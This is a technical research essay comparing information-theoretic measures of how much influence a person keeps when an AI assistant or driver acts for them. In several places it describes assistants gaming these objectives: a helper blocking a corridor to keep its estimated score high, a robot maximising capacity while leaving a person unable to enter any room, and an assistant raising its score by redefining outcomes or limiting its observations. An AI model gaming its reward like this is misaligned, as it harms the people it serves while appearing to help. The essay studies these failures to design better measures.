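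The next table compares the measures on the running example. It assumes that the person is equally likely to choose each place they can reach, with two places reachable on foot and four by car.

| Measure | Alone, on foot | Obedient | Half-obedient | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the count (bits) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance (km²) | 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Entropic choice, uncorrected (bits) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
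| Entropic choice, corrected (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Immediate choice (bits) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capacity (bits) | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 0 |

Every measure except capacity gives the three drivers the same score.

Helpers trained on these measures often helped in the experiments. In a foraging game where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, a helper rewarded for the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one rewarded whenever the leader was. In another test, an agent handed out resources to two simulated consumers with different tastes. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the agent assigned resources at random, 8% when it trained on their preferences, and 7 to 8% when it trained on their choice.

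One failure came from maximising the leader's choice. The leader's goal lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, where few moves were possible. When the helper looked only a short way ahead but gave much weight to later rewards, it blocked the entrance, which kept the leader's estimated choice high. Longer horizons prevented this. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. It opened a door for the leader at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor free at 1 and 2, so only a two-step horizon worked in both tasks. They suspect that the estimate mixes the empowerment of both agents.

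### Whose reach do side-effect penalties protect?

Two other reachability measures have a different purpose, which is to stop an AI agent from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise the agent for the average loss of reachability over all states:

penalty = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

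Here |S| is the number of states, and the baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. R(x; s) measures how well the agent could get from x to s using its best policy, discounted by the number of steps. It therefore measures the AI's reach, and people are part of the environment. In one test case, for example, a hungry customer waits at the end of a sushi conveyor belt, and the agent should leave the dish alone rather than take it to keep the world unchanged.

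Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set of auxiliary tasks, which can be random. For each task i, Q_i(s, a) is how well the AI could do after taking action a in state s:

penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, doing nothing)|

The ability measured here is again the AI's own. The formula penalises gains as well as losses, partly because an agent that avoided shutdown would otherwise receive no penalty for the ability it kept.

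Neither penalty would deter the driver. It can still go to all four places after any trip, so its own reach is unchanged apart from travel times. Protecting the AI's reach will often protect people's as well, since both can use an unbroken vase. But when the AI controls access, it can keep its own reach while people lose theirs. A robot driver that kept the passenger's house key could still unlock the door at any time, while the passenger could no longer leave on foot.

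Putting the person's policies into Krakovna and colleagues' formula would not be enough if the formula ignored the number of steps. Someone who rides with the carrier every day eventually reaches the clinic with probability 1, whatever they request.

Yang and colleagues have relative reachability and attainable utility preservation in mind when they argue that reachability doesn't change if a bystander loses influence but every state stays accessible. Their argument holds for both measures.

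Whether it also holds for a count depends on what is counted. Yang and colleagues' example, in which the bystander's actions all come to lead to one state, resembles the driver who always goes to the station. The number of possible places falls to one, so a count based on the driver's actual policy detects the loss. The carrier is a harder case because all four places still occur.

### When is a count good enough?

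Counts of reachable states and related measures take little computation and need no model of what the person wants. The Lunar Lander bonus, for example, needed only ten simulated runs per state, so the copilot could learn while people played. Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate choice from observed changes of state, whereas computing another agent's capacity requires knowing its possible actions and having a simulator of the environment. In the tests above, assistants trained with these measures usually raised success.

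Computational demands are now a weaker argument for using the variance. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with an estimate of mutual information under the agents' current behaviour. The method also works without a model of the person's goals, and it outperformed earlier methods on more complex versions of the block grid.

The argument from success depends on what the assistant can do. In the block and door tests, the assistant changed the surroundings and the person walked, so more reachable cells generally meant more cells to choose from. A driver or a copilot can produce the outcome itself. Training it on the count alone does not reward it for following requests, because the obedient driver and the carrier earn the same reward. A simple check is to tally the destinations separately for each request. The carrier's four tallies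 would look alike, however many places they included in total.

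## What does channel capacity register, and what does it add together?

Channel capacity is based on this comparison between requests, with the driver's behaviour held fixed. If the driver starts ignoring the passenger, capacity falls to zero even if the car still goes to all four places.

Capacity is still a single number, though, and it reflects two things. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes that the mutual information in empowerment measures both how controllable outcomes are and how varied they are. The formula from the first section shows how they combine:

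I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) measures the variety of outcomes, and H(S|A) measures the part of that variety that the person's actions do not determine. An assistant can increase both, but channel capacity reflects only the difference between them.

### A change that capacity misses

| Case | Variety of outcomes (bits) | Not settled by the person (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, on foot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
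| Obedient driver | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half-obedient driver | 2 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| Carrier | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Driver with eight destinations | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Replacing the walk with the half-obedient driver moves the person from (1, 0) to (2, 1.55). Capacity alone reflects the loss of influence but not the two extra destinations.

In the last row, even the loss disappears. Suppose the car serves four more places, which makes eight, and the driver goes to the requested one 62.7% of the time. The other seven share the remaining 37.3% equally, at 5.33% each. With requests spread evenly, the variety is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The unsettled part is

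0.627 × log₂(1/0.627) + 7 × 0.0533 × log₂(1/0.0533) = 0.42 + 1.58 = 2.00 bits.

Capacity is therefore 1 bit, the same as on foot, even though the person now has four times as many possible destinations and can't count on reaching any of them. An evaluation that reported only capacity would show no effect from the driver. Yet the success rate rises from 25% to 62.7% for someone who wants all eight places equally often, and falls from 100% to 62.7% for someone who only ever wants the shop or the park.

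Capacity is a reasonable measure of influence, but that does not justify using it to measure options as well. Over many trips, the walker and the passenger could each convey 1 bit per trip through where they end up, so they have the same amount of influence. That bit is all of the variety in the walker's destinations but only a third of the variety in the passenger's. Reporting H(S) and H(S|A) separately, with and without the assistant, preserves all of this information, since readers can subtract H(S|A) from H(S) to get the influence, then divide by H(S) to get its share of the variety.

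The variety H(S) and the unsettled part both depend on how the person acts, and capacity uses the behaviour that makes the difference between them largest. Suppose the person still walks to the near places and calls the half-obedient driver only for the clinic and the station. The capacity of 1.31 bits then describes someone who calls the car for 26% of trips, with a variety of 1.71 bits and an unsettled part of 0.40. A person who wants all four places equally often calls it for half their trips, which gives a variety of 1.95 bits and an unsettled part of 0.77. The unsettled part is about half as large under the maximising behaviour because that behaviour mostly avoids the unreliable driver. When the maximising behaviour differs between two conditions, some of the apparent effect of the assistant comes from that difference, so it helps to report the terms for one fixed pattern of wants too.

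H(S|A) also includes uncertainty from chance events that have nothing to do with the assistant. If the driver always obeyed, but closed roads diverted half the trips to one of the four places at random, the figures would again be 2 and 1.55. The term measures all the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the person's action is known, so finding the assistant's share takes a further calculation.

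### Influence when the person can react

So far, the passenger has made one request and taken one trip, but over several trips they can see where the car went and adjust. The original definition of empowerment leaves out this adjustment because it is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and only the final result counts. In a closed-loop version, later actions can depend on what has happened so far. Salge, Glackin and Polani expected the choice between the two to make little difference in most scenarios and noted that closed-loop calculations are much harder.

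With an unreliable assistant, the difference can be large. Suppose the half-obedient driver's passenger has time for two rides and may skip the second. If the passenger must decide everything in advance, a second ride doesn't help, because its result replaces that of the first, and capacity stays at 0.45 bits. If they can see where the first ride ends and ask again only when it is the wrong place, they reach their intended destination with probability 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.859. The place they are aiming for then gives 1.19 bits of information about where they end up. An open-loop measure would miss more than half of this person's influence, because it leaves out their ability to correct mistakes.

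Feedback also makes ordinary mutual information unreliable. Permuter, Weissman and Goldsmith, in *Finite State Channels with Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback*, describe a channel whose output is a fair coin toss whatever the input. If the sender uses each output as the next input, the mutual information between the two sequences approaches 1 bit per step, although the channel transmits nothing. The carrier's passenger could produce the same effect by asking each day to go where the car went the day before. Over five trips, the requests and destinations would share 8 bits of information, 2 for each of the four requests that repeat an earlier destination, though no request influenced where the car went.

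Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, solves this problem by respecting the order of events:

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Sᵢ | S₁…Sᵢ₋₁)

For each trip i, directed information measures how much the requests made so far reveal about that trip's destination, beyond what earlier destinations already reveal. A later request that copies an old destination therefore adds nothing, and the carrier's passenger gets 0 bits. The other 8 bits flow from destinations to requests. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) builds on Massey's result that the two flows always add up to the ordinary mutual information, here 0 + 8 = 8.

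Abel and colleagues use "plasticity" for an agent's capacity to be shaped by what it observes, and prove that it equals the empowerment of the agent's environment. They also prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. For a person with an assistant, plasticity would include both learning from experience and following the assistant's lead, and the total wouldn't distinguish between them.

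*Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea behind directed information to Hans Marko's work in the 1960s on dialogue between two parties. Marko applied it to the behaviour of a pair of monkeys and used the word "dictator" for a pattern in which one animal influenced the other more than it was influenced in return. The paper also explains that the measure is hard to use because it depends on whole sequences. Five trips, each with four possible requests and four possible places, allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, different histories.

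Closed-loop measures, which take feedback into account, are still in development. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) propose one in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* and report that it works better in noisy and occasionally hostile environments.

An action can come before an outcome without causing it, because both may have a common cause. For example, a driver might read the passenger's calendar and go wherever it says, ignoring requests. If the passenger follows the same calendar, each request comes before the matching trip, so the directed information from requests to trips can reach 2 bits even though the car would have gone there anyway. Salge, Glackin and Polani therefore define the channel by intervention. In this example, that means setting the request independently of everything else, such as by asking for the park on a clinic day, and seeing where the car goes.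 They allow ordinary observations to be used only if one can rule out both a common cause and any influence of the outcome on the action.

### What people could do and what they actually do

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that the behaviour that achieves the maximum in the capacity formula serves to score a situation, not to model the person. That behaviour usually involves choosing at random, which people pursuing a goal tend not to do. Someone with N possible goals needs at most log₂ N bits to pursue whichever one they have, so they can leave any capacity beyond that unused without any failing on their part.

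The passenger who accepts the obedient driver's suggestion of the station every morning still has a capacity of 2 bits, but their effective empowerment, which is calculated from their actual behaviour, falls to zero. It is also zero for a passenger who has always wanted the station and chooses it freely each day, and it would rise if an assistant made someone so indecisive that they began to pick places at random. Low effective empowerment can therefore mean either that a person has lost influence or that they know what they want.

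A person can also be wrong about what their actions do. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, separates objective empowerment, which uses the real effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent expects. If the carrier's passenger believes that the car follows requests, they have 2 bits of subjective empowerment and no objective empowerment. A passenger who wrongly believes that the obedient driver ignores them has 2 bits of objective empowerment and no subjective empowerment, and may stop asking. The paper also defines "true" empowerment as what an agent can actually do, as opposed to what its environment permits or what it believes possible.

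Effective empowerment is practical because researchers can estimate it from observed behaviour, without testing requests that nobody makes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses it to gauge the capability of AI agents that act through text. The main work on assistants is *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*.

### Training an assistant on effective empowerment

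Myers and colleagues reward an assistant for the influence that a person's actions have on later states. The objective is

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ ; S⁺ | Sₜ)

Here Aₜ is the person's action at time t, Sₜ is the current state, and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value close to 1 gives more weight to the distant future, both in the sum and in the choice of S⁺. Because the formula sums over time, the assistant has a reason to act now in ways that give the person more influence later.

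Calculating this directly would require the probability of every future state, so Myers and colleagues train neural networks to estimate a ratio instead. One network turns the situation and both parties' actions into a list of numbers. A second does the same without the person's action, and a third encodes a future state. Training raises the match between situations and the futures that really followed them, and lowers it for futures taken from other situations. The difference between the first two networks' matches with a given future then approximates, up to a constant,

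log [P(future | situation, person's action) / P(future | situation)]

The assistant receives this quantity as its reward. In the car example with evenly spread requests, the half-obedient driver receives log₂(0.625/0.25) = 1.32 when the car goes where the passenger asked, and log₂(0.125/0.25) = −1 when it goes elsewhere. The average is 0.625 × 1.32 − 0.375 × 1 = 0.45 bits, which equals the mutual information found earlier. The carrier always receives log₂ 1 = 0.

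The first two networks also receive the assistant's current action, and Myers and colleagues found that this helps, especially on harder tasks. It does no harm in their set-up because the person and the assistant act simultaneously and the person can still influence the assistant's later actions. But if a data set recorded the request and the resulting drive as a single step, the obedient driver would score zero, as it does under Franzmeyer and colleagues' corrected measure.

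Myers and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects effective empowerment to how well the person does:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

J is the person's average reward over all the things they might want, e is the constant 2.718, and β describes how strongly the person favours better actions. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Every possible state is as likely as any other to be what the person values.
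- Every state can come about, given enough time.
- The person chooses better actions more often, in a specific mathematical sense known as Boltzmann rationality.
- γ is close enough to 1, so the measure looks far ahead.

Under the bound, high effective empowerment rules out a low average reward, but someone can have a high reward and no influence, like a passenger whose driver always guesses correctly. The proof also relies on a limit in which the future state is so distant that the present action no longer affects it directly. The action and the state remain related because both reflect what the person wants. The theorem therefore applies to people who pursue a goal over a long period, and gives less support for using the measure to judge the effect of a single choice.

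The experiments used simulated people. In the grid with two movable blocks, the method learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' variance measure but ended up about equal. With more blocks, it did clearly better, while the variance measure did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a cooking game in which an imitation of a human player prepares dishes while the assistant moves ingredients around the kitchen. The table gives the average scores.

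| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Variance measure | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one game, the assistant waited for the player to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the player's lead. But the scores in the table measure success and don't show whether the players gained more possible outcomes, more control over them, or both.

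*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing by training an assistant to complete only text that a language model finds predictable. The method selects the longest completion whose overall probability stays above a threshold, so that a programmer can leave routine code to the assistant and concentrate on design decisions. In the two-part formula, predictable text has little variety, so a person gives up few bits by not writing it. But a person may still care about making a choice that others can easily guess. A driver who followed this principle would set off for the shop without asking a passenger who goes there nine days in ten. On the tenth day, the passenger would need some way to object, as a programmer can by deleting the suggested code.

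### Seven switches and four rooms

The theorem's first assumption, that every state is equally likely to matter, is far from true of most situations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. They construct an example to show what can go wrong when an assistant maximises capacity even when the assumption fails.

A person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one of them. A board has seven switches that do nothing except change position. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. The robot doesn't know which room the person wants. Its two possible policies are to enable the switches and block the doors, or to enable the doors and freeze the switches.

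With the switches enabled, the person has eight distinguishable choices at each step: seven flips and waiting. Trying a door has the same effect as waiting. Three steps allow 8³ = 512 different courses of events, so capacity is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. With the doors enabled, the person can enter any of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub throughout. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 courses of events, so capacity is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits.

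| Robot's policy | Capacity (bits) | Rooms the person can enter | Information about the person's goal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enable the switches | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Enable the doors | 3.70 | 4 | 2 |

A robot that maximised the person's capacity would therefore choose the switches, which give 5.30 bits more, and leave the person unable to reach any goal. The last column gives goal revelation, the mutual information between the person's goal and the resulting course of events. With the doors blocked, nothing happens when someone keeps trying to enter a room, so the course of events is the same whichever room they want. They could use the switches to signal the room's number, but that would not open the door.

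The same ranking holds for any number of steps if there are more switches than goals, and the margin grows without limit as switches or steps increase. The ranking also holds if only the final state matters, rather than the whole course of events. Up to three flips can leave the board in 64 different positions, which gives 6 bits, while the doors lead to four rooms or the hub, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.

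Separating the two terms doesn't help here. Nothing happens by chance under either policy, so the figures are (9, 0) and (3.70, 0), and the switches still score higher. The measure fails because capacity treats every distinguishable outcome alike, so a gain in something trivial can outweigh a loss in something important. Suppose the carrier, who ignores all requests for a destination, lets the passenger choose among 32 radio stations. If the description of the outcome includes the radio, the passenger has log₂ 32 = 5 bits of capacity. That is more than the walker's 1 bit or the 2 bits with the obedient driver, although the passenger has no say in where the car goes.

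Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example is deliberately extreme, but even in random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, the same state scored highest on both capacity and goal revelation only 57.8% of the time. Myers and colleagues give an everyday example of the opposite trade. A family that has a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, so an assistant that maximised the family's empowerment might discourage them from having one.

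### Who decides which outcomes count?

An obvious remedy is to leave trivial things out of the description of the outcome. If the description includes the room but not the switches, the first policy's capacity falls from 9 bits to zero and the second's stays at 3.70 bits. The original definition of empowerment already allows for this, because it counts only what the agent perceives. Salge, Glackin and Polani suggest choosing sensors to direct behaviour, for example by calculating empowerment only for location if an agent should concentrate on moving around.

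Some restriction is necessary in any case. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out that if an agent could perceive every action it had ever taken, each sequence of actions would count as a different outcome, and empowerment would be the same everywhere, namely the logarithm of the number of possible sequences. Records of AI assistants can easily have this problem. If the carrier logs each request and the description of the outcome includes the log, the passenger has at least 2 bits of influence through the log alone. A chat transcript likewise includes the user's own messages, so a measure applied to the whole transcript would show influence even if the assistant ignored every word.

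Empowerment is appealing partly because it lets an assistant help a person without a model of what they want. Restricting the outcomes requires at least part of such a model, because it means deciding what counts as an outcome. Sen's objection to counting alternatives, that someone has to evaluate them, applies here too.

It also matters who makes the decision. If designers make it, they may leave out something a particular user cares about. A passenger who commutes for two hours a day may care about the radio more than a designer would expect. Leaving the decision to the assistant is riskier, because it could raise its score by changing the description instead of helping. Myers and colleagues warn of a similar problem when an assistant can limit the information in its own observations.

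The person affected has the best claim to decide what matters, and this is easier than describing their goals. A passenger can say that the destination matters and the radio doesn't without knowing where they will want to go next week. Their answer may still change, and most people would struggle to list in advance everything they might come to care about. A partial solution is to calculate the two terms separately for the destination, the route and the radio. The carrier's passenger would then have 5 bits of influence over the radio and none over the destination, and readers could weigh the two. But someone still has to choose the list, and an evaluator who left out the destination would report only the gain in influence over the radio.

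## Can influence over an outcome be divided between the person and the assistant?

However an evaluator describes the outcome, capacity measures only the person's influence on it. The remaining uncertainty, H(S|A), combines the effects of the assistant's choices and chance, and a better driver would improve only the assistant's choices.

Separating the two takes a third variable, U, for the assistant's discretion, which is the part of its behaviour that the person's actions do not determine. For the half-obedient driver, U is whatever the driver settles before hearing the request. With probability 0.5 that is "go where the passenger asks", and with probability 0.125 each it is one of the four places. The uncertainty that remains once the request is known then splits in two, which gives three terms altogether:

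H(S) = I(A;S) + I(U;S|A) + H(S|A,U)

The first term is the person's influence. The second is the additional information about the destination that comes from knowing the assistant's discretion when the request is already known. The third is chance. The passenger's request and the half-obedient driver's discretion together determine the destination, so the third term is zero and the whole 1.55 bits come from the driver's discretion.

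| Case | Person | Assistant's discretion | Chance | Total variety (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, on foot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Obedient driver | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Half-obedient driver | 0.45 | 1.55 | 0 | 2 |
| Carrier | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Obedient driver, roads often closed | 0.45 | 0 | 1.55 | 2 |

The last row is the earlier case in which closed roads divert half the trips at random. A list of requests and destinations would look the same for this driver and the half-obedient one, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of U.

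The middle term measures the assistant's influence only if U is independent of A. If the driver and the passenger follow the same calendar, the first term overstates the passenger's influence.

### Whom to credit first

The formula credits the person first and gives the assistant what remains. The reverse order is equally valid:

H(S) = I(U;S) + I(A;S|U) + H(S|A,U)

Half the time, the half-obedient driver chooses the destination, and knowing that choice removes all 2 bits of uncertainty about where the car will go. The other half, the driver leaves the choice to the passenger, and knowing this removes none. When the driver's discretion is counted first, it therefore accounts for 1 bit on average, and the passenger's request accounts for the other 1. When the request is counted first, it accounts for 0.45 bits and the driver's discretion for 1.55.

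The difference depends on whether the passenger knows when the driver will obey. Suppose a dashboard light comes on before each trip on which the driver will obey. The passenger then has 2 bits of influence when the light is on and none when it is off, an average of 1 bit. They can wait until the light is on to ask for the clinic. Without the light, they can't tell whether the driver will obey a given request, and they have 0.45 bits.

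One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over both. This gives the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which credits each player with the average of what they add over all the orders in which the players could join. The passenger's share is (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.73 bits, and the driver's is 1.27 bits. These figures describe a passenger whose dashboard light works on a random half of their trips. For a passenger who never gets a warning, 0.45 bits is the better figure because it measures what they can do with the knowledge they have.

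### Giving the combination its own part

Both orders assign every bit to either the person or the assistant, even though some of the outcome may depend on the two together. The extreme case is a staircase light with a switch at each end. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the position of one gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it. The calculation therefore assigns the whole bit to whichever switch comes second.

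Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed separating out such joint effects. Their partial information decomposition divides what two sources reveal about an outcome into four parts: one unique to each source, a redundant part that either source supplies, and a synergistic part that only the combination supplies. The staircase light is all synergy. For the half-obedient driver, the parts have to satisfy three equations:

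- redundant + unique to the person = 0.45
- redundant + unique to the assistant = 1
- all four parts together = 2

The method also needs a definition of redundancy, because three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Williams and Beer calculate how much information each source provides about each possible outcome, take the smaller amount for each outcome, and average those amounts. The request provides 0.45 bits about each destination and the driver's discretion provides 1 bit, so redundancy is 0.45 bits and nothing is unique to the person.

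| Part (bits) | Williams and Beer's redundancy | No redundancy between independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to the person | 0 | 0.45 |
| Unique to the assistant | 0.55 | 1 |
| Redundant | 0.45 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 1 | 0.55 |

The left-hand column is odd, because the passenger's request and the driver's discretion are unrelated. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) objected that this definition does not fully capture redundancy. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) explain that the problem arises because two sources can supply the same amount of information without supplying the same information. For example, if a target records two independent coin tosses, the coins share 1 bit of information about it according to Williams and Beer's measure.

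One argument for giving the person a unique part of zero is based on how useful each source is for prediction. Someone betting on where the half-obedient driver will go wins 62.5% of the time whether they know only the request or only the driver's discretion. For any other bet on the destination, knowing the discretion is at least as good as knowing the request. Some researchers hold that a source has no unique information exactly when the other source is at least as good for every such bet, a condition they call the Blackwell property. This condition doesn't measure the passenger's influence, since the passenger still decides the destination on half the trips.

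Liardi and colleagues report at least 19 approaches to the decomposition since 2010 and no consensus on which is best, partly because several properties people want from it contradict each other. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three of them cannot all hold: no part is negative, information about a compound outcome adds up in the usual way, and relabelling the outcomes changes nothing. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by reporting the three totals, 0.45, 1 and 2, which are the same under every definition.

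Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, use a version of the Shapley value instead of measuring redundancy. It assigns one part of the information to each source and one to the pair. The pair's part is the information that relationships between two variables at a time do not explain. For the staircase light, this method assigns 0 bits to each switch and 1 bit to the pair. For the half-obedient driver, it assigns 0.73 bits to the person, 1.27 to the assistant and 0 to the pair, the same as the simple average.

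### Discretion is not the same as what the assistant did

These formulas can miss the person's influence if U is replaced with a real assistant's recorded behaviour, which is an easy substitution to make. Let D be the place the driver drove to. The car ends up at D, so someone who knows D learns nothing more about where it ends up from the request, and I(A;S|D) = 0. If the assistant's influence is counted first, the passenger's influence comes out as zero, even with the obedient driver.

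The error comes from conditioning on a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect. The passenger influences the destination only by influencing where the driver drives, so holding the driving fixed removes the influence being measured. This is also why Franzmeyer and colleagues' corrected measure of choice scored the obedient driver at zero. Averaging the two orders only halves the error, giving 1 bit each to the passenger and a driver who always complies. Crediting the person first avoids the error. The obedient driver's passenger then gets 2 bits, and the half-obedient driver's passenger gets 0.45, whether the assistant's variable is D or U.

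In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020) developed a general method for separating what a variable adds from what it passes on. In their example, a late train delays a second train, which delays a third. The second train's intrinsic contribution is only the delay it adds to the one it inherited. To calculate it, they write each variable as a function of its causes and its own independent noise term, then trace the final outcome back to the noise terms. A variable that only copies its cause contributes nothing. By this standard, the obedient driver contributes 0 bits, and the half-obedient driver's contribution is that of U.

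They also describe a document that three authors write in turn, each adding a section. Each author's intrinsic contribution is the section they added. But the last author could have rewritten everything, and so in another sense had the most influence. Janzing and colleagues regard both senses as valid. The obedient driver resembles a last author who could change the document but doesn't, and the figure of 0 bits doesn't include the driver's power to change the outcome.

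Isolating the discretion does not give a unique answer either, because different kinds of discretion can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the four places lie on a circular route, and another driver decides before each trip how many stops to go past the requested one. The number is zero with probability 0.625, and one, two or three with probability 0.125 each. The passenger reaches the requested place 62.5% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time, as with the half-obedient driver.

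| Whom to credit first | Half-obedient driver: person / assistant | Overshooting driver: person / assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.45 / 1.55 | 0.45 / 1.55 |
| Assistant | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.73 / 1.27 | 1.23 / 0.77 |

The average assigns the larger part to the assistant in one case and to the person in the other, even though nobody could tell the two drivers apart from a record of requests and destinations. For the overshooting driver, Ay and colleagues' method produces a third result, assigning 0.45 bits to the person, none to the assistant and 1.55 bits to the pair.

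The two drivers do differ in a way that matters to a passenger. If the overshooting driver announced "one stop too far today", the passenger could ask for the stop before the one they wanted and always arrive at the right place. When the half-obedient driver has already picked a place, no request makes any difference. Janzing and colleagues defend this kind of dependence on the underlying mechanism with the example of an encrypted text, which reveals nothing about the original without the key, even though the original clearly contributed to it.

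That defence is sound for someone who can learn the key or the number of stops, but most people using an assistant cannot. The person-first figure is the same for both drivers and depends only on how the assistant responds to each request, so it is the safest of the three to report as the person's influence. Supporting a claim about how much the assistant controls requires knowing how it makes its decisions.

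### Measures designed for several agents

Researchers who study empowerment have met the same problem in groups of robots and game characters. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, treat two agents in a shared environment as two senders using one communication channel. They describe the combinations of rates at which both can send information through the environment, with limits on each agent and on the total, rather than assigning each agent a single number. For the half-obedient driver, with the driver's behaviour held fixed, the limits are 1 bit for the person, 1.55 for the assistant and 2 for both together. At the two extremes, the full 2 bits are split into 0.45 for the person and 1.55 for the assistant, or 1 for each. These are the splits given by the two orders of crediting.

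The limits on the individual agents assume that each knows what the other does. Capdepuy and colleagues point out that agents acting simultaneously cannot know each other's actions unless they draw on a common source of information, so they define a second set of limits that uses only common information. If the passenger and the driver have none, the limits are 0.45 bits for the passenger and 1 bit for the driver, or 1.45 bits in total. The remaining 0.55 bits of variety depend on the combination of their actions, and neither controls them separately.

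Their approach separates the person's part from the assistant's and shows when the division is ambiguous. In one example, two agents on a line of tiles can each move left, move right or stay. When they are two tiles apart, they cannot collide, and each controls its own position completely, which amounts to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The order in which they are credited then makes no difference. When they are next to each other, each can block the other, and the total falls from 3.17 bits to 2.5, or to about 2.58 if they coordinate.

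Guckelsberger and colleagues introduced coupled empowerment in 2016 to control a companion character in a dungeon game. The companion maximises a weighted sum of several empowerments, including its own and the player's. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) describes a scene in which two enemies threaten both characters. The companion first escapes, then rescues the player and finally defends itself, although nobody programmed that sequence.

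The method calculates the player's empowerment separately, then combines it with the companion's in a weighted sum. With equal weights, an action that raises the companion's empowerment by 3 bits and lowers the player's by 1 increases the total by 2, so an evaluator would need the separate terms rather than the total. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) reverses the sign of the player's term to create an opponent that tries to reduce the player's empowerment. Whether the character helps or opposes the player therefore depends entirely on the weights.

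The sum can also include transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to what another agent perceives. Salge and Polani recommend the human-to-robot version, because a robot that maximises it will stay where the human can affect it and will respond to the human reliably. In their account, the human can influence the robot either by changing its surroundings directly or by doing something that the robot notices and reacts to. A passenger's request is an example of the second. If the robot perceives where the car is, transfer empowerment equals the capacity already found for each driver.

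Transfer empowerment therefore isolates the person's part, but it doesn't measure the assistant's discretion or give separate values for the two routes. It is also high for any consistent response. A driver who always went to the park when asked for the clinic, to the clinic when asked for the station, and so on around the circle would score the full 2 bits without ever taking the passenger where they asked to go. Salge and Polani reply that people can learn how a reliable robot responds and use their own actions as commands. That only works if the passenger has time to learn the pattern before they need to get somewhere.

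Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, give each agent its own channel from its actions to its own future state. They treat the other agents' actions as noise in that channel. To make the calculation manageable, they approximate the effects of actions as linear and repeatedly adjust each agent's way of acting until none can gain by changing its own. Each agent gets a separate figure, which corresponds to crediting that agent first, before the others.

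The method was tested on two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each with its own motor. When each agent maximised its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright, where it held back the weaker one. When the right-hand agent instead maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left one swung upright even in cases where its motor was too weak to do so when each agent maximised its own. The same measure can therefore show an agent losing or gaining influence because of its neighbour.

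An assistant's obedience is harder to fit into this scheme. The channel calculation treats the agents' action sequences as independent, so if driving is one of the assistant's actions, all its driving counts as noise, even when the passenger asked for it. To credit the passenger, a modeller would have to treat the assistant's rule for responding to requests as part of the environment and count only its discretionary choices as its actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' method of averaging over the robot's actions can include that rule directly.

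### Amount or share?

All these figures are amounts. Dividing an amount by the total variety gives a share, which can lead to a different conclusion. For example, a house might have ten settings, such as the heating, the blinds and the door lock, each with two equally likely states. The resident controls one setting, and an assistant controls the other nine. A second house has only one such setting, which the resident controls. Both residents have 1 bit of influence, but that is a tenth of the total variety in the first house and all of it in the second.

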